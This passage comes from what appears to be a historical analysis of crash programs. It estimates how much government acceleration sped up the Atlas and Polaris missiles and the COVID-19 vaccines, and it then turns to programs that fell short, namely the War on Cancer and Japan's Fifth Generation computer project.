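The program therefore saved roughly four to eleven years. The upper figure is weaker because it assumes a peacetime government would have had little interest in a bomb. If the government had wanted one but been in no hurry, the program would have saved closer to four to six years, with a compression factor between 2 and 2.6.

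## Long-range missiles in the Cold War: Atlas and Polaris, 1954–1960

A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. In the 1950s the United States hurried two long-range missiles into service. Atlas was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which the Air Force launched from American soil. Polaris had a shorter range, but a submarine could fire it from underwater close to the Soviet Union.

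The United States developed Atlas and Polaris without the pressure of a shooting war, and private contractors did most of the work. Americans knew little about the progress of their rival, the Soviet Union. The speed-up is easier to measure for these programs than for the wartime ones because officials wrote down target dates before they decided to hurry.

### The warhead that made Atlas practical

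In January 1951 the Air Force gave the aircraft company Convair a contract to study a long-range missile. The Air Force wanted a rocket that could carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and typically land within 1,500 feet of the target, according to Neufeld (1990), the Air Force's official historian of the program. Such a rocket would have been enormous, and nobody knew how to guide it so precisely. Until 1954 the project also had low priority, too little money and frequent changes of policy.

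By late 1952, progress on the hydrogen bomb suggested that a much lighter warhead could be far more destructive. The expected weight fell from 7,000 pounds to 3,000, according to Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*. A lighter warhead needs a smaller rocket, and a more powerful warhead can land farther from its target and still destroy it. Convair's early design had five engines with a combined thrust of 600,000 pounds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Atlas that went into service had three main engines with a combined thrust of 387,000 pounds.

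Two groups of experts drew the consequences in February 1954. GAO's *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), an audit for Congress, summarizes both. The existing plan called for an operational missile some time after 1965. RAND proposed accepting a miss of two to three miles and relying on familiar techniques, and expected this to save at least five years. Two days later a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that a well-supported program could field its first missiles in six to eight years, between 1960 and 1962. (A chronology of 1964 in the same magazine, *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*, gives the committee's estimate as five to six years, but the auditors' version comes with calendar dates and is probably right.)

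### Atlas under top priority

On 14 May 1954 the Air Force gave Atlas its highest priority and ordered work to go ahead "to the maximum extent that technology would allow". Bernard Schriever took charge of a new office in California that July. From late 1955 he could bypass most of the usual reviews and answer directly to a committee chaired by the Secretary of the Air Force.

Under a policy Schriever called concurrency, the Air Force developed the missile, tooled up to produce it, built its bases and prepared its crews at the same time. It also ordered a second ICBM, Titan, as a backup, and hired separate companies to make the major parts of each missile (Neufeld, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency*, 2020). Aircraft manufacturers complained that so much competition was slowing the work. Trevor Gardner, the Air Force official who had pushed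 hardest for the missile, replied that competition saved time as well as protecting against failure.

By May 1960 the Air Force had committed about $7 billion to its ballistic missiles, which GAO called the largest military program the country had ever undertaken. But the U.S. Space Force notes that budget cuts slowed missile work in 1956 and 1957. The government reversed the cuts after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Some of the acceleration after Sputnik therefore only made up for time lost to the cuts.

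Atlas made its first successful flight on 17 December 1957 and its first at full range on 28 November 1958. The Air Force declared it operational in September 1959, five years and four months after the priority order and slightly sooner than von Neumann's committee had thought possible. But "operational" meant very little at first. In October 1959, three missiles were on alert, standing in the open at a base in California. RAND had envisioned 80 dispersed launchers by then.

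Atlas arrived more than six years ahead of the old date of after 1965, a compression factor of at least 2.2. Much of that gain came from the lighter warhead and the looser accuracy requirement, which would have shortened the program even at ordinary priority. It seems reasonable to guess that the new design would have taken eight to ten years from 1954 at that priority. Compared with that estimate, the crash program saved about three to five years, a factor of 1.5 to 1.9.

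Atlas was built in a hurry and did not stay in service long. Its liquid oxygen boiled away, so crews could not keep it fueled and ready, and its first launch sites were easy to destroy. The last Atlas squadron went off alert in 1965, about when the plan before the speed-up would have delivered the first squadron.

### Polaris and its moving dates

The Navy came to ballistic missiles late, joining the Army's program for Jupiter, a liquid-fueled missile with a range of 1,500 nautical miles, in November 1955. According to FAS's *SLBM*, the two services scheduled a version for surface ships by January 1960 and one for submarines by January 1965. Sailors disliked the idea of handling liquid oxygen at sea, so the Navy also studied a solid-fueled Jupiter. It would have weighed about 80 tons, and a large submarine could have carried only four.

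At a Navy-sponsored study in the summer of 1956, the physicist Edward Teller predicted that a one-megaton warhead could soon be far lighter. "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" he asked, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. Engineers had also found that adding large amounts of powdered aluminum made solid fuel much more powerful. With a lighter warhead and stronger fuel, they could envision a missile of about 15 tons, and a submarine could carry sixteen of them. On 8 December 1956, the Secretary of Defense allowed the Navy to leave the Jupiter program and build the new missile.

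The schedule then changed repeatedly:

| Plan | First submarine in service | 1,500-mile missile in service |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter plan, 1955–56 | January 1965 | January 1965 |
| First Polaris plan, early 1957 | 1963 | 1965 |
| Plan approved on 9 December 1957 | Early 1962 | Mid-1963 |
| Later revision, about the end of 1957 | Late 1960 | Not known |
| What happened | 15 November 1960 | Mid-1962 |

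Sources disagree about when the first Polaris plan expected a working submarine. Watson's *The Strategic Missile Submarine Force and APL's Role in Its Development* gives 1963 as the planned start of missile tests and 1965 as the planned date for a working submarine. But a secret 1957 planning study, the Naval Warfare Analysis Group's *Introduction of the Fleet Ballistic Missile into Service*, put the first submarine on station during 1963 and six in the fleet by 1965. A retrospective account from Livermore, which designed the warhead, also gives 1963 as the first operational date. The study is the best evidence, because the Navy's chief, Admiral Arleigh Burke, adopted its approach as the basis for planning in January 1957.

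Less than three weeks after Sputnik, the Navy proposed the dates in the third row. To meet them, it would first field an interim missile, the A-1, with a range of 1,200 miles. Soon afterward, Admiral William Raborn, who ran the program, promised a submarine by the end of 1960, according to the blog Naval Gazing (2021). George Kistiakowsky, a chemist advising the White House, wrote in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian* that he thought the date was realistic.

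The Navy had no time to design a new submarine, so it took an attack submarine already under construction, cut it in half and inserted a 130-foot section with sixteen missile tubes. The submarine, renamed the *George Washington*, fired its first two missiles from under water on 20 July 1960 and left on patrol four months later.

### Three years or five

Livermore describes that patrol as a full five years ahead of the original schedule, but this compares the first, limited version with the planned date for the complete system. The 1957 planners had expected to start with a range of about 1,150 miles and reach 1,500 later, so the A-1 should be compared with the missile they planned for 1963, and its successor, the A-2, with the one they planned for 1965.

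| Goal | Clock starts | Time taken | Planned time | Years saved | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Polaris patrol | December 1956 | 3.9 years | 6.1 to 7.1 years | 2 to 3 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| First Polaris patrol | December 1957 | 2.9 years | 5.1 to 6.1 years | 2 to 3 | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| 1,500-mile Polaris in service | December 1956 | About 5.5 years | 8.1 to 9.1 years | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 1.7 |

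The acceleration after Sputnik thus saved about three years. Treating Polaris as an emergency probably saved more than that, because the program already had the Navy's highest priority in December 1956, before Sputnik. Official dates are also often optimistic, and a slower program might well have missed 1963. But the planners of 1957 had asked for a modest force to avoid taking money from other ships. Part of the delay they accepted was a budget choice, which any government could have reversed without a crash program.

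### What the Navy gave up

Robert Wertheim, an officer who worked on the missile's payload, recalls in *The Development and Evolution of the FBM System* that the schedule took precedence over performance. The A-1 had less range, a weaker warhead and lower reliability than the goals for 1965. The A-2 made up all three shortfalls about 18 months later. The size of the range shortfall is slightly uncertain because sources differ on the A-1's range. The U.S. Navy's *Polaris System Speedup* (1960), a memo from Burke's office to the admirals, gives 1,200 miles, while Spinardi's *Success and successors* (2009) gives about a thousand. These may be the same distance, since 1,200 ordinary miles equal about 1,040 nautical miles.

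Watson reports that the cost of speeding up Polaris also led the Navy to cancel a jet seaplane and two cruise missiles in 1957 and 1958. In a 1955 letter, Burke had promised Raborn whatever money and people he needed, and warned that their work would disrupt many other programs.

### Failures in flight and in storage

The Navy released Polaris designs for production long before it finished testing them. Only 5 of the first 17 test flights went as planned, and Wertheim thinks the rules adopted later would probably have ended the program. By April 1960, after thirty full-scale flights, Burke could call the results excellent in his memo.

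The missiles did worse once they had been at sea. Special Projects Office (1963), the minutes of a meeting of the office that ran Polaris, reports the results when submarines fired missiles taken from patrol. The *George Washington* had two clear successes in four shots. The second submarine had one in four and took more than 24 hours to fire them all. The Navy recalled its missiles for inspection and repair, and a third submarine then had two successes in three shots. Eleven shots are too few for a reliable rate, but three successes in the first eight is poor for a weapon that had been on patrol for two years.

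The warhead had a worse fault. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (1987), Miller, Brown and Alonso of Livermore disclosed that a safety mechanism deteriorated with age, so that a large fraction of Polaris warheads would have been duds. Livermore eventually replaced the faulty part of the design. Miller, Brown and Alonso blame the 1958–1961 moratorium on nuclear tests, which kept the laboratory from developing a warhead that would be safe without the mechanism. They were arguing against further limits on testing, so they had a reason to stress this cause. Haste cannot be the whole explanation either, since about a third of American warhead designs deployed after 1958 later needed nuclear tests to deal with some problem.

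The emergency program sped up Polaris by less than three years if the endpoint is a dependable weapon rather than the first patrol. The early missiles' unreliability mattered less for deterrence than it would have in a war, because Soviet leaders could not know how many would fail.

Thor and Jupiter offer a closer test of overlapping. The Defense Department approved both in November 1955, and they had the same weight, thrust, engine manufacturer and intended range. The Army ran each Jupiter's engines on the ground before flying it. The Air Force had also planned to test Thor on the ground first, but it moved the flights forward by seven months, while a dispute over who would pay for the test stands delayed the stands by ten months. As a result, it was trying to fly Thors more than a year before it had tested a complete one on the ground.

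GAO found that Jupiter's flights went better than Thor's. Thors needed an average of four months' work after reaching the launch site, while Jupiters flew within a month. When a faulty fuel pump began destroying missiles of several types, the Army stopped flying for about three months to fix it and had no more such failures. GAO judged that the Air Force, which kept flying, could have saved one Thor and one Atlas without delaying anything.

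That is good evidence that the Air Force carried overlapping too far, but not that it lost time overall. Thors began arriving in Britain in September 1958, while Jupiter was still awaiting deployment overseas at the end of 1960. Both diplomacy and engineering affected those dates. The Air Force had also refused to show GAO many of its records. Jupiter's designers, led by Wernher von Braun, had more experience with large rockets than anyone else in the country.

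### Did the planning method matter?

The Navy gave much of the credit for Polaris to the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT. Planners listed every step in the project and the steps that had to come before it. For each one, engineers supplied an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic time, which PERT combined:

expected time = (optimistic + 4 × likely + pessimistic) / 6

A step that might take 4, 6 or 14 weeks was therefore expected to take 7. A computer added up the times along each chain of steps to find the longest, called the critical path. The Navy magazine *All Hands* publicized PERT in "SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt" (1960), months before the first Polaris patrol.

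In his 1972 history of the program, the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky disputed that the management system itself had sped up the work. He argued that the charts and computers mainly protected Raborn's office by persuading outsiders that it was superbly managed, so it won its battles for money and priority, and auditors left it alone. In a passage that Laufer (2014) quotes, Sapolsky wrote that it didn't matter whether the charts and computers worked, as long as "certain people for a certain period of time believed that they did". In his view, the freedom that came from this belief sped up the work. Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, thinks Sapolsky's study deserves more credit than it has received.

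Chao (2026) takes the older view that PERT accelerated the schedule, and adds that it gave thousands of people a common language for uncertainty. That benefit is plausible because the program had no prime contractor, so a small Navy office had to coordinate the work of many companies. Wertheim also mentions automated planning, but only in a list that includes flexible contracts, support from the president down, and rewarding people who reported bad news.

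The dates support Sapolsky. The Navy began developing PERT in early 1958, after it had approved the new schedule and decided to cut a submarine in half. PERT may have helped the Navy keep to that schedule, but it can't explain how the Navy came to set it. Atlas had by then been running for more than three years without PERT, and it saved about as much time as Polaris.

Titan shows what could happen without such protection. In March 1959 Schriever's organization asked for money so that Titan could use fuels that could be stored in the missile for a year, which would cut the time to launch from 15 minutes to 30 seconds. Headquarters did not agree until November, and it pushed the operational date back by five months. GAO heard informally that the obstacle was a lack of money.

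### The missile gap

Americans hurried because they feared that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than they did. The fear had some basis, since a Soviet ICBM flew successfully in August 1957, four months before Atlas did. But the Americans had little evidence of how many the Soviets were building. In 1954 the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* reported having no firm intelligence on which missiles the Soviets were developing, and later estimates relied heavily on what Soviet industry could produce if it tried.

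The missile gap did not exist. The Soviet Union led in test flights but deployed only a handful of its first ICBM. The rocket was huge because it was designed for a heavy warhead, and it was too cumbersome to base in large numbers. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. By then the United States had dozens of Atlas missiles and several Polaris submarines in service.

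## COVID-19 vaccines, 2020–2021

To develop a new vaccine, researchers normally choose a target on the virus, design a candidate, and test it in cells and animals. A phase 1 trial then gives it to fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, mainly to check its safety. Phase 2 uses up to several hundred people to compare doses and look for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo in thousands of people. The company then applies for a license and expands production. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, puts the usual total at ten years or more. The record before COVID-19 was four years, according to Gross and Sampat.

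Companies go slowly partly to protect their money. Each phase costs more than the last, so they prefer to see one phase's results before paying for the next.

In 2020 the United States authorized two COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's sequence was published. Moderna, a small American company, developed one, and Pfizer developed the other with its German partner BioNTech. The government's crash program, Operation Warp Speed, was a partnership between the health and defense departments. It aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021.

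| Event | Moderna | Pfizer-BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese researchers publish the virus's genetic sequence | January 2020 | January 2020 |
| First human trial begins | 16 March | 29 April |
| Government announces Operation Warp Speed | 15 May | 15 May |
| Phase 3 begins | 27 July | 27 July |
| Company requests emergency authorization | 30 November | 20 November |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes the vaccine | Later in December | 11 December |

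An emergency authorization temporarily permits the use of an unlicensed product. Ahmed (2020) reported that Britain and Canada had approved the Pfizer vaccine by 10 December, so the American program did not determine how quickly every country approved a vaccine.

### The head start

Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Tiny droplets of fat carry the mRNA into the body's cells. The cells make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognize. Developers can adapt this method to a new virus quickly because they need its genetic sequence but do not have to grow the virus.

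The mRNA technology took far longer to develop than the vaccines themselves. D'Souza and colleagues credit a decade of publicly funded research on coronaviruses, mRNA delivery and protein stabilization. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* traces the chemistry of stable mRNA, and the fat droplets that carry it into cells, back several decades. According to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, BioNTech and Moderna had each spent about ten years on research, largely with investors' money, without bringing a product to market.

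Human trials of Moderna's vaccine began two months before the government announced Warp Speed, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, and trials of Pfizer's began two weeks before, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*. But the government was already helping Moderna through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for early mRNA research and helped to run Moderna's trials. Measuring the state's contribution from the announcement would therefore understate it.

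### How the work went faster

According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the vaccine companies mostly followed the traditional steps but overlapped them. One company took three weeks to review its phase 2 data and start moving to phase 3, which might normally have taken six months. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started phase 3 before finishing phase 1. At least half began human trials before completing certain animal studies. They ran these studies alongside the trials or relied on results from earlier vaccines of the same type.

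One company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and chose a dose likely to work, accepting that it might be larger than necessary. That saved time in the trials but may have wasted vaccine while it was scarce. D'Souza and colleagues cite simulations in which giving smaller doses to more people could have saved lives, even if each smaller dose gave considerably less protection.

The FDA also worked faster. In one case it issued guidance in two weeks that would typically have taken a year.

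Warp Speed backed six vaccines of three types. Two were mRNA vaccines, two (AstraZeneca and Janssen) used a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike protein, and two (Novavax and Sanofi/GSK) used the purified protein. This variety mattered because vaccines of one type tend to fail together, whereas Scherer's example of ten parallel approaches assumed that each succeeded or failed independently.

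D'Souza and colleagues estimated the chances of success for 20 vaccine candidates then in development. The four most promising each had a 28.8 percent chance. If their outcomes had been independent, the chance that at least one would work would have been 74.3 percent. Because three were of the same type, it was 63.1 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine would have raised it to 65.8 percent, although that vaccine's own chance was only 21.6 percent. Backing all 20 would have raised it to 87.3 percent.

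These estimates now look pessimistic, since four of Warp Speed's six vaccines eventually won American approval. The historical success rate of below 7 percent that D'Souza and colleagues also cite is for vaccines sponsored outside industry. The same research found a rate of 39.8 percent for industry's own programs, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Operation Warp Speed*. Companies developed all six Warp Speed vaccines.

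The program paid for large-scale manufacturing during the trials. According to Moderna's contract, published by HHS, the health department, doses had to be ready for the whole country as soon as a trial showed the vaccine worked. By December 2020 officials had also given 18 supply contracts priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move such orders ahead of others.

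GAO reports that the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. D'Souza and colleagues give an official budget of $18 billion, though some officials put the total at $26 billion to $30 billion. D'Souza and colleagues estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $26 billion a day, so even the highest figure is little more than one day's cost.

### Two companies, two deals

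According to Moderna, a $955 million government contract covered all of its allowable development costs. About half of that money came in July, when Moderna decided on a much larger phase 3 trial after talks with the FDA and Warp Speed (Federal Laboratory Consortium, *BARDA pledges another $472M for Moderna COVID-19 vaccine effort*). In August the government also agreed to buy 100 million doses for up to $1.525 billion, or roughly $15 each.

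Pfizer refused government money to develop its vaccine. BioNTech and Pfizer funded the trial themselves (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020, *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine*). The government instead promised to buy 100 million doses at $19.50 each, about $2 billion in all (FDAnews, *Moderna Lands $1.5 Billion Vaccine Contract From Operation Warp Speed*). It would pay only if the FDA authorized the vaccine.

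Economists call the two methods push funding, which pays for the attempt, and pull funding, which pays for success, and Moderna's deals combined them. In an example from D'Souza and colleagues, two vaccines each cost $1 billion to develop, but one has a 50 percent chance of success and the other 10 percent. To attract the second company with a prize alone, the government must offer $10 billion. If it offers both companies that prize, it will pay $6 billion on average. Paying both companies' costs directly would take $2 billion. But push funding can go to people who are not serious about delivering a product, so D'Souza and colleagues favor a mixture.

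Pfizer offers the closest test of whether federal development money mattered, because it took none. It used the same technology as Moderna, started phase 3 on the same day and won authorization first. A large company evidently did not need federal money to develop a vaccine quickly, at least when it had a guaranteed buyer and a helpful regulator.

Moderna had far less money of its own. It raised $1.3 billion from investors in May 2020 to start production before the vaccine was approved, according to Precision Vaccinations' *US Government’s Commitment Reaches $955 Million For mRNA Vaccine Candidate*. But without government funding, it would probably have struggled to pay for a 30,000-person trial and new production lines at the same time.

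### Waiting for infections

A phase 3 vaccine trial cannot end until enough volunteers have caught the disease. Moderna's main result rested on 196 cases, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccinated group, as reported in Healio's *FDA committee recommends authorizing second COVID-19 vaccine in US* (2020). The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented roughly 94 percent of cases.

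The wait depends on the number of cases needed (C), the number of volunteers in each group (n), the share of the placebo group who would fall ill in a year (r) and the share of cases the vaccine prevents (e):

years of waiting = C / (n × r × (2 − e))

In Moderna's trial, vaccinated volunteers fell ill at a rate of 3.3 per 1,000 people per year, according to ContagionLive. The placebo group's rate was 17 times as high, or about 56 per 1,000. If a similar trial needs 150 cases, the wait is:

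| Volunteers in both groups | Illnesses per 1,000 people per year on placebo | Weeks to reach 150 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 56 | 9 |
| 30,000 | 28 | 18 |
| 30,000 | 5.6 | 88 |
| 60,000 | 5.6 | 44 |

Money can pay for more volunteers but can't make the disease more common, so the severity of the American epidemic helped the trials. Moderna's trial had recorded 95 cases by 7 November, about 15 weeks after it began, and 196 two weeks later. Part of the increase came from volunteers who had recently completed their two doses and whose infections now counted, but infections were also rising across the country.

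A smaller 2021 trial of Moderna's vaccine in young adults had too few cases to measure protection precisely. *Efficacy of Messenger RNA–1273 Against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Acquisition* reports 4 symptomatic cases after two doses and 14 in the unvaccinated comparison group. The estimated protection was 71 percent, but the margin of error ran from below zero to 92 percent.

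Some of the time went to fixed waiting periods. Pfizer's volunteers received their second dose three weeks after the first, and the trial counted cases only from a week after the second dose. The FDA's decision also relied on about two months of safety follow-up after the second dose for the typical volunteer, while a license application normally includes at least six months.

Pfizer took almost 17 weeks from the start of phase 3 to request authorization, and the FDA took another three to decide. If Pfizer had injected every volunteer on the first day, the gap between doses and the two months of follow-up would still have taken about 12 weeks. Regulators could have accepted a shorter follow-up, but they would have known less about side effects.

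Even Pfizer's full trial was too small to reveal rare side effects. In early use, about 11 people had a severe allergic reaction for every million doses of the vaccine. Trial participants received some 43,000 doses of the vaccine, so at that rate about half a case would have been expected.

### The shortage of doses

Vaccine production fell behind schedule. Moderna and Pfizer had contracts to supply 200 million doses by the end of March 2021, but by 31 January they had released 63.7 million, enough to give two doses each to about a tenth of Americans.

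GAO found that most vaccine factories were already busy before the pandemic, and that few plants could fill vials under sterile conditions. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had previously arrived within a week. Trained staff, especially experienced managers, were also scarce. The government sped up visas for foreign technicians, lent two factories 16 quality-control staff from the Defense Department, and had Army engineers oversee plant expansions.

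These measures helped, but companies still needed time to train people and set up complicated equipment. At-risk production was more valuable because it started this slow work months earlier. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that having Warp Speed's production capacity ready three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States. That estimate comes from a model, and nobody measured how many months the program saved.

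### Comparison with the Second World War

Officials had the wartime model in mind from early on. On 9 February 2020 the White House adviser Peter Navarro called for a vaccine "Manhattan Project". Gross and Sampat find that Warp Speed resembled OSRD's programs in backing rival approaches, manufacturing products before they were proven to work, and putting speed first. They also compare the publication of the virus's sequence with the Tizard mission, since both gave researchers abroad something they needed to begin.

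That comparison slightly overstates the importance of the sequence. American laboratories had failed to produce the magnetron, while any country with patients and a modern laboratory could soon have sequenced the virus itself.

OSRD worked on dozens of problems, while the pandemic effort focused on vaccines and drugs. OSRD also had one customer, the military, which could order its people to use the results, whereas the vaccines had to reach the whole population through the states and a fragmented health system. The wartime Allies shared research closely, but Warp Speed did not work with the Chinese or Russian vaccine programs.

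Gross and Sampat see the lack of coordination outside vaccines as a weakness. They know of no organization in 2020 that looked for gaps and shared out scarce supplies, as the Committee on Medical Research had done in World War II. Many teams ran separate trials of one drug, hydroxychloroquine, and nobody set priorities for research on questions such as masks and school closures.

The government gave most of the money to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a small agency for emergency medicines, rather than to the much larger NIH. BARDA had authority to spend less than $3 billion between 2014 and 2018, but its pandemic contracts reached $26.5 billion by April 2021. Gross and Sampat suggest that established agencies, with routines such as peer review, may find it harder to change direction quickly. They caution that outsiders don't yet know exactly why officials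 chose BARDA.

### Programs that followed

The government found it hard to keep up the pace. It renamed Warp Speed and dissolved it by the end of 2021. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that the health department had no adequate plan to replace the Defense Department's specialists. D'Souza and colleagues say the effort soon returned to ordinary bureaucracy and struggled to respond to new variants.

Programs for tests and treatments ran alongside the vaccine effort with less money and looser management. The testing program helped 32 products gain authorization and helped supply more than 840 million tests. The treatment program backed several antibody drugs and paid for their manufacture before trials had finished, but the drugs soon became less effective as the virus evolved.

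Later programs borrowed some of these methods:

- In May 2022 the government awarded about $577 million to nine centers for discovering antiviral drugs, according to *A high-throughput response to the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*. It canceled the funding in March 2025, before the centers had produced an approved drug.
- Project NextGen sought better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. *Project NextGen* reports that it announced more than $1.4 billion in August 2023 and over $500 million more that October. Its main purpose was to produce clinical data, a less demanding goal than delivering hundreds of millions of doses by a set date.

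In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. In *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) warn that increased scrutiny of such research could threaten decades of progress.

These programs are weak evidence about whether Warp Speed's methods work elsewhere, because none combined money, authority and urgency as Warp Speed did. D'Souza and colleagues argue that the full model suits only urgent problems with a well-defined technical goal, fairly mature science and too little commercial reward. They think Alzheimer's disease is a poor candidate, since much of the basic science is missing and a successful drug would earn enormous profits anyway.

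### Public trust

A vaccine ends a pandemic only if people take it, and the program's speed made some Americans uneasy. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who said they would definitely or probably get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September. It recovered to 60 percent in late November, after Pfizer and Moderna had announced strong trial results.

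The timing suggests that trial evidence reassured people, although the presidential election also affected the debate. The long trials may therefore have saved some time later, because fewer people needed persuading. The FDA also tried to build confidence by holding its advisers' meetings in public. In an FDA statement (2020), its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, called openness critical to public confidence.

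### How much time the program saved

D'Souza and colleagues credit Operation Warp Speed with cutting vaccine development from ten years to ten months. But earlier mRNA research, the companies' own decisions, the FDA's speed and the high rate of infection contributed to that reduction too. The ten-year baseline also includes vaccines for which there was little demand.

A fairer baseline for the whole emergency response is an mRNA vaccine that companies wanted to sell but developed one step at a time. That might have taken two and a half to four years, with four years being the previous record. The baseline for Warp Speed alone is what would have happened without it if the companies and the FDA had still hurried. Pfizer's vaccine might then have arrived at about the same time, or up to three months later if the company had been less sure of a buyer. Warp Speed probably sped up supply by more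 than that, perhaps by three to nine months.

| Measures removed | Goal | Clock starts | Time taken | Likely time without them | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emergency measures | First US authorization | January 2020 | 11 months | 30 to 48 months | 2.7 to 4.4 |
| Warp Speed only | First US authorization | May 2020 | 7 months | 7 to 10 months | 1 to 1.4 |
| Warp Speed only | First 64 million doses | May 2020 | 8.5 months | 11.5 to 17.5 months | 1.4 to 2.1 |

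The estimates for Warp Speed alone are guesses informed mainly by Pfizer's experience. They leave out the program's value as insurance. If Pfizer's vaccine had failed, the program's funding of Moderna through phase 3 might have saved many more months. Measuring from the start of the two companies' mRNA research, about ten years before the pandemic, lowers the speedup factor for the whole emergency response to between 1.1 and 1.3.

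## State programs that fell short: cancer from 1971 and machine intelligence in the 1980s

Most of the programs described so far delivered what their sponsors wanted. People remember and study successes more than failures, so judging by these programs alone would make state acceleration look more reliable than it is. The search for synthetic penicillin failed, but the Allies had natural penicillin to fall back on. The American campaign against cancer and two government programs to build intelligent machines had no such fallback. Each of the three put a great deal of public money behind an ambitious technical goal and raised hopes of early results, though none was a crash program on the wartime scale.

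### The campaign against cancer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer. He called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken men to the moon. Campaigners, who were even more hopeful, had bought a newspaper advertisement in December 1969 telling Nixon that he could cure cancer. Some members of Congress wanted a cure in time for the country's 200th birthday in 1976.

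Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971. According to *The US President's Cancer Panel*, the theme of a "War on Cancer" helped win bipartisan support for much more funding. The Act enlarged and reorganized the National Cancer Institute, the main federal agency for cancer research. The Act also required the institute's director to look for better ways to prevent, detect and treat the disease, according to *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey*. The institute's yearly budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $760 million in 1976.

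Death rates nevertheless rose for almost twenty years before they began to fall. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, give these figures for yearly deaths per 100,000 Americans, adjusted for age:

| | 1970 | Peak | 2006 | Change, 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 249.3 | 279.8 (1990) | 221.1 | −11 percent |
| Women | 163.0 | 175.3 (1991) | 153.7 | −6 percent |

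*The role of aging in cancer* reports that the overall cancer death rate was 27 percent lower in 2019 than in 1971. *Meeting the Healthy People 2020 Objectives to Reduce Cancer Mortality* explains that the number of deaths kept rising even after the rate began to fall, because the population was growing and aging. The age-adjusted rate is the fairer measure, but it also reflects changes in smoking, so its rise and fall can't be attributed entirely to research. Lung cancer deaths among men rose until about 1990 because so many had smoked decades earlier, and then fell as fewer men smoked.

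The usual explanation for the disappointment is that nobody in 1971 knew what turned a normal cell into a cancer cell. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, began after the discovery of fission. Cancer doctors did have some successes by 1971. Min Chiu Li and Roy Hertz had reported in 1956 that a single drug could clear a rare cancer of the placenta, and combinations of drugs were curing some children with leukemia. But researchers could not predict which drugs would work against other cancers, because they did not know what had gone wrong inside the cells. In 1976, the target date for a cure, Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer when altered. Researchers did not identify the first such altered gene in a human tumor until 1982.

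Defenders of the campaign reply that its research paid off later. One type of leukemia shows how long this could take. Researchers had noticed an abnormal chromosome in patients' cells in 1960. Over the next quarter century they found that it joins two genes into one, which makes an enzyme that never switches off. A drug that blocks the enzyme, imatinib, won American approval in 2001 and turned a usually fatal disease into one that most patients can live with for many years. *The role of aging in cancer* also points to better treatments for melanoma and to drugs that help the immune system attack tumors, but says the overall effect on death rates is not an unqualified success.

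This is a good defense of the spending but weak evidence that it sped up progress, because imatinib arrived thirty years after the Act and nobody knows how long the same discoveries would have taken on a smaller budget. The shortfall may also have causes other than gaps in biological knowledge. Weber (2020), in *Cancer research*, thinks that the large programs needed better organization, with a firmer aim of getting treatments to patients quickly, and that productive scientists needed more freedom to explore. He also observes that each new cancer initiative since 1971 has renewed people's confidence.

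### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer that would store knowledge and reason from it. The ministry had already helped Japanese companies come to dominate memory chips. *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), a critical account, says the ministry also wanted to answer the charge that Japan only copied American technology.

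A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, borrowed young engineers from computer companies, which also did much of the work under contract. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) gives $500 million, which may be the planned amount, since it cites a planning report from 1981.

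The project was based on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions, and the computer works out what follows. For example, given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can conclude that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. According to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, this kind of inference from stored knowledge would be the core of future computing.

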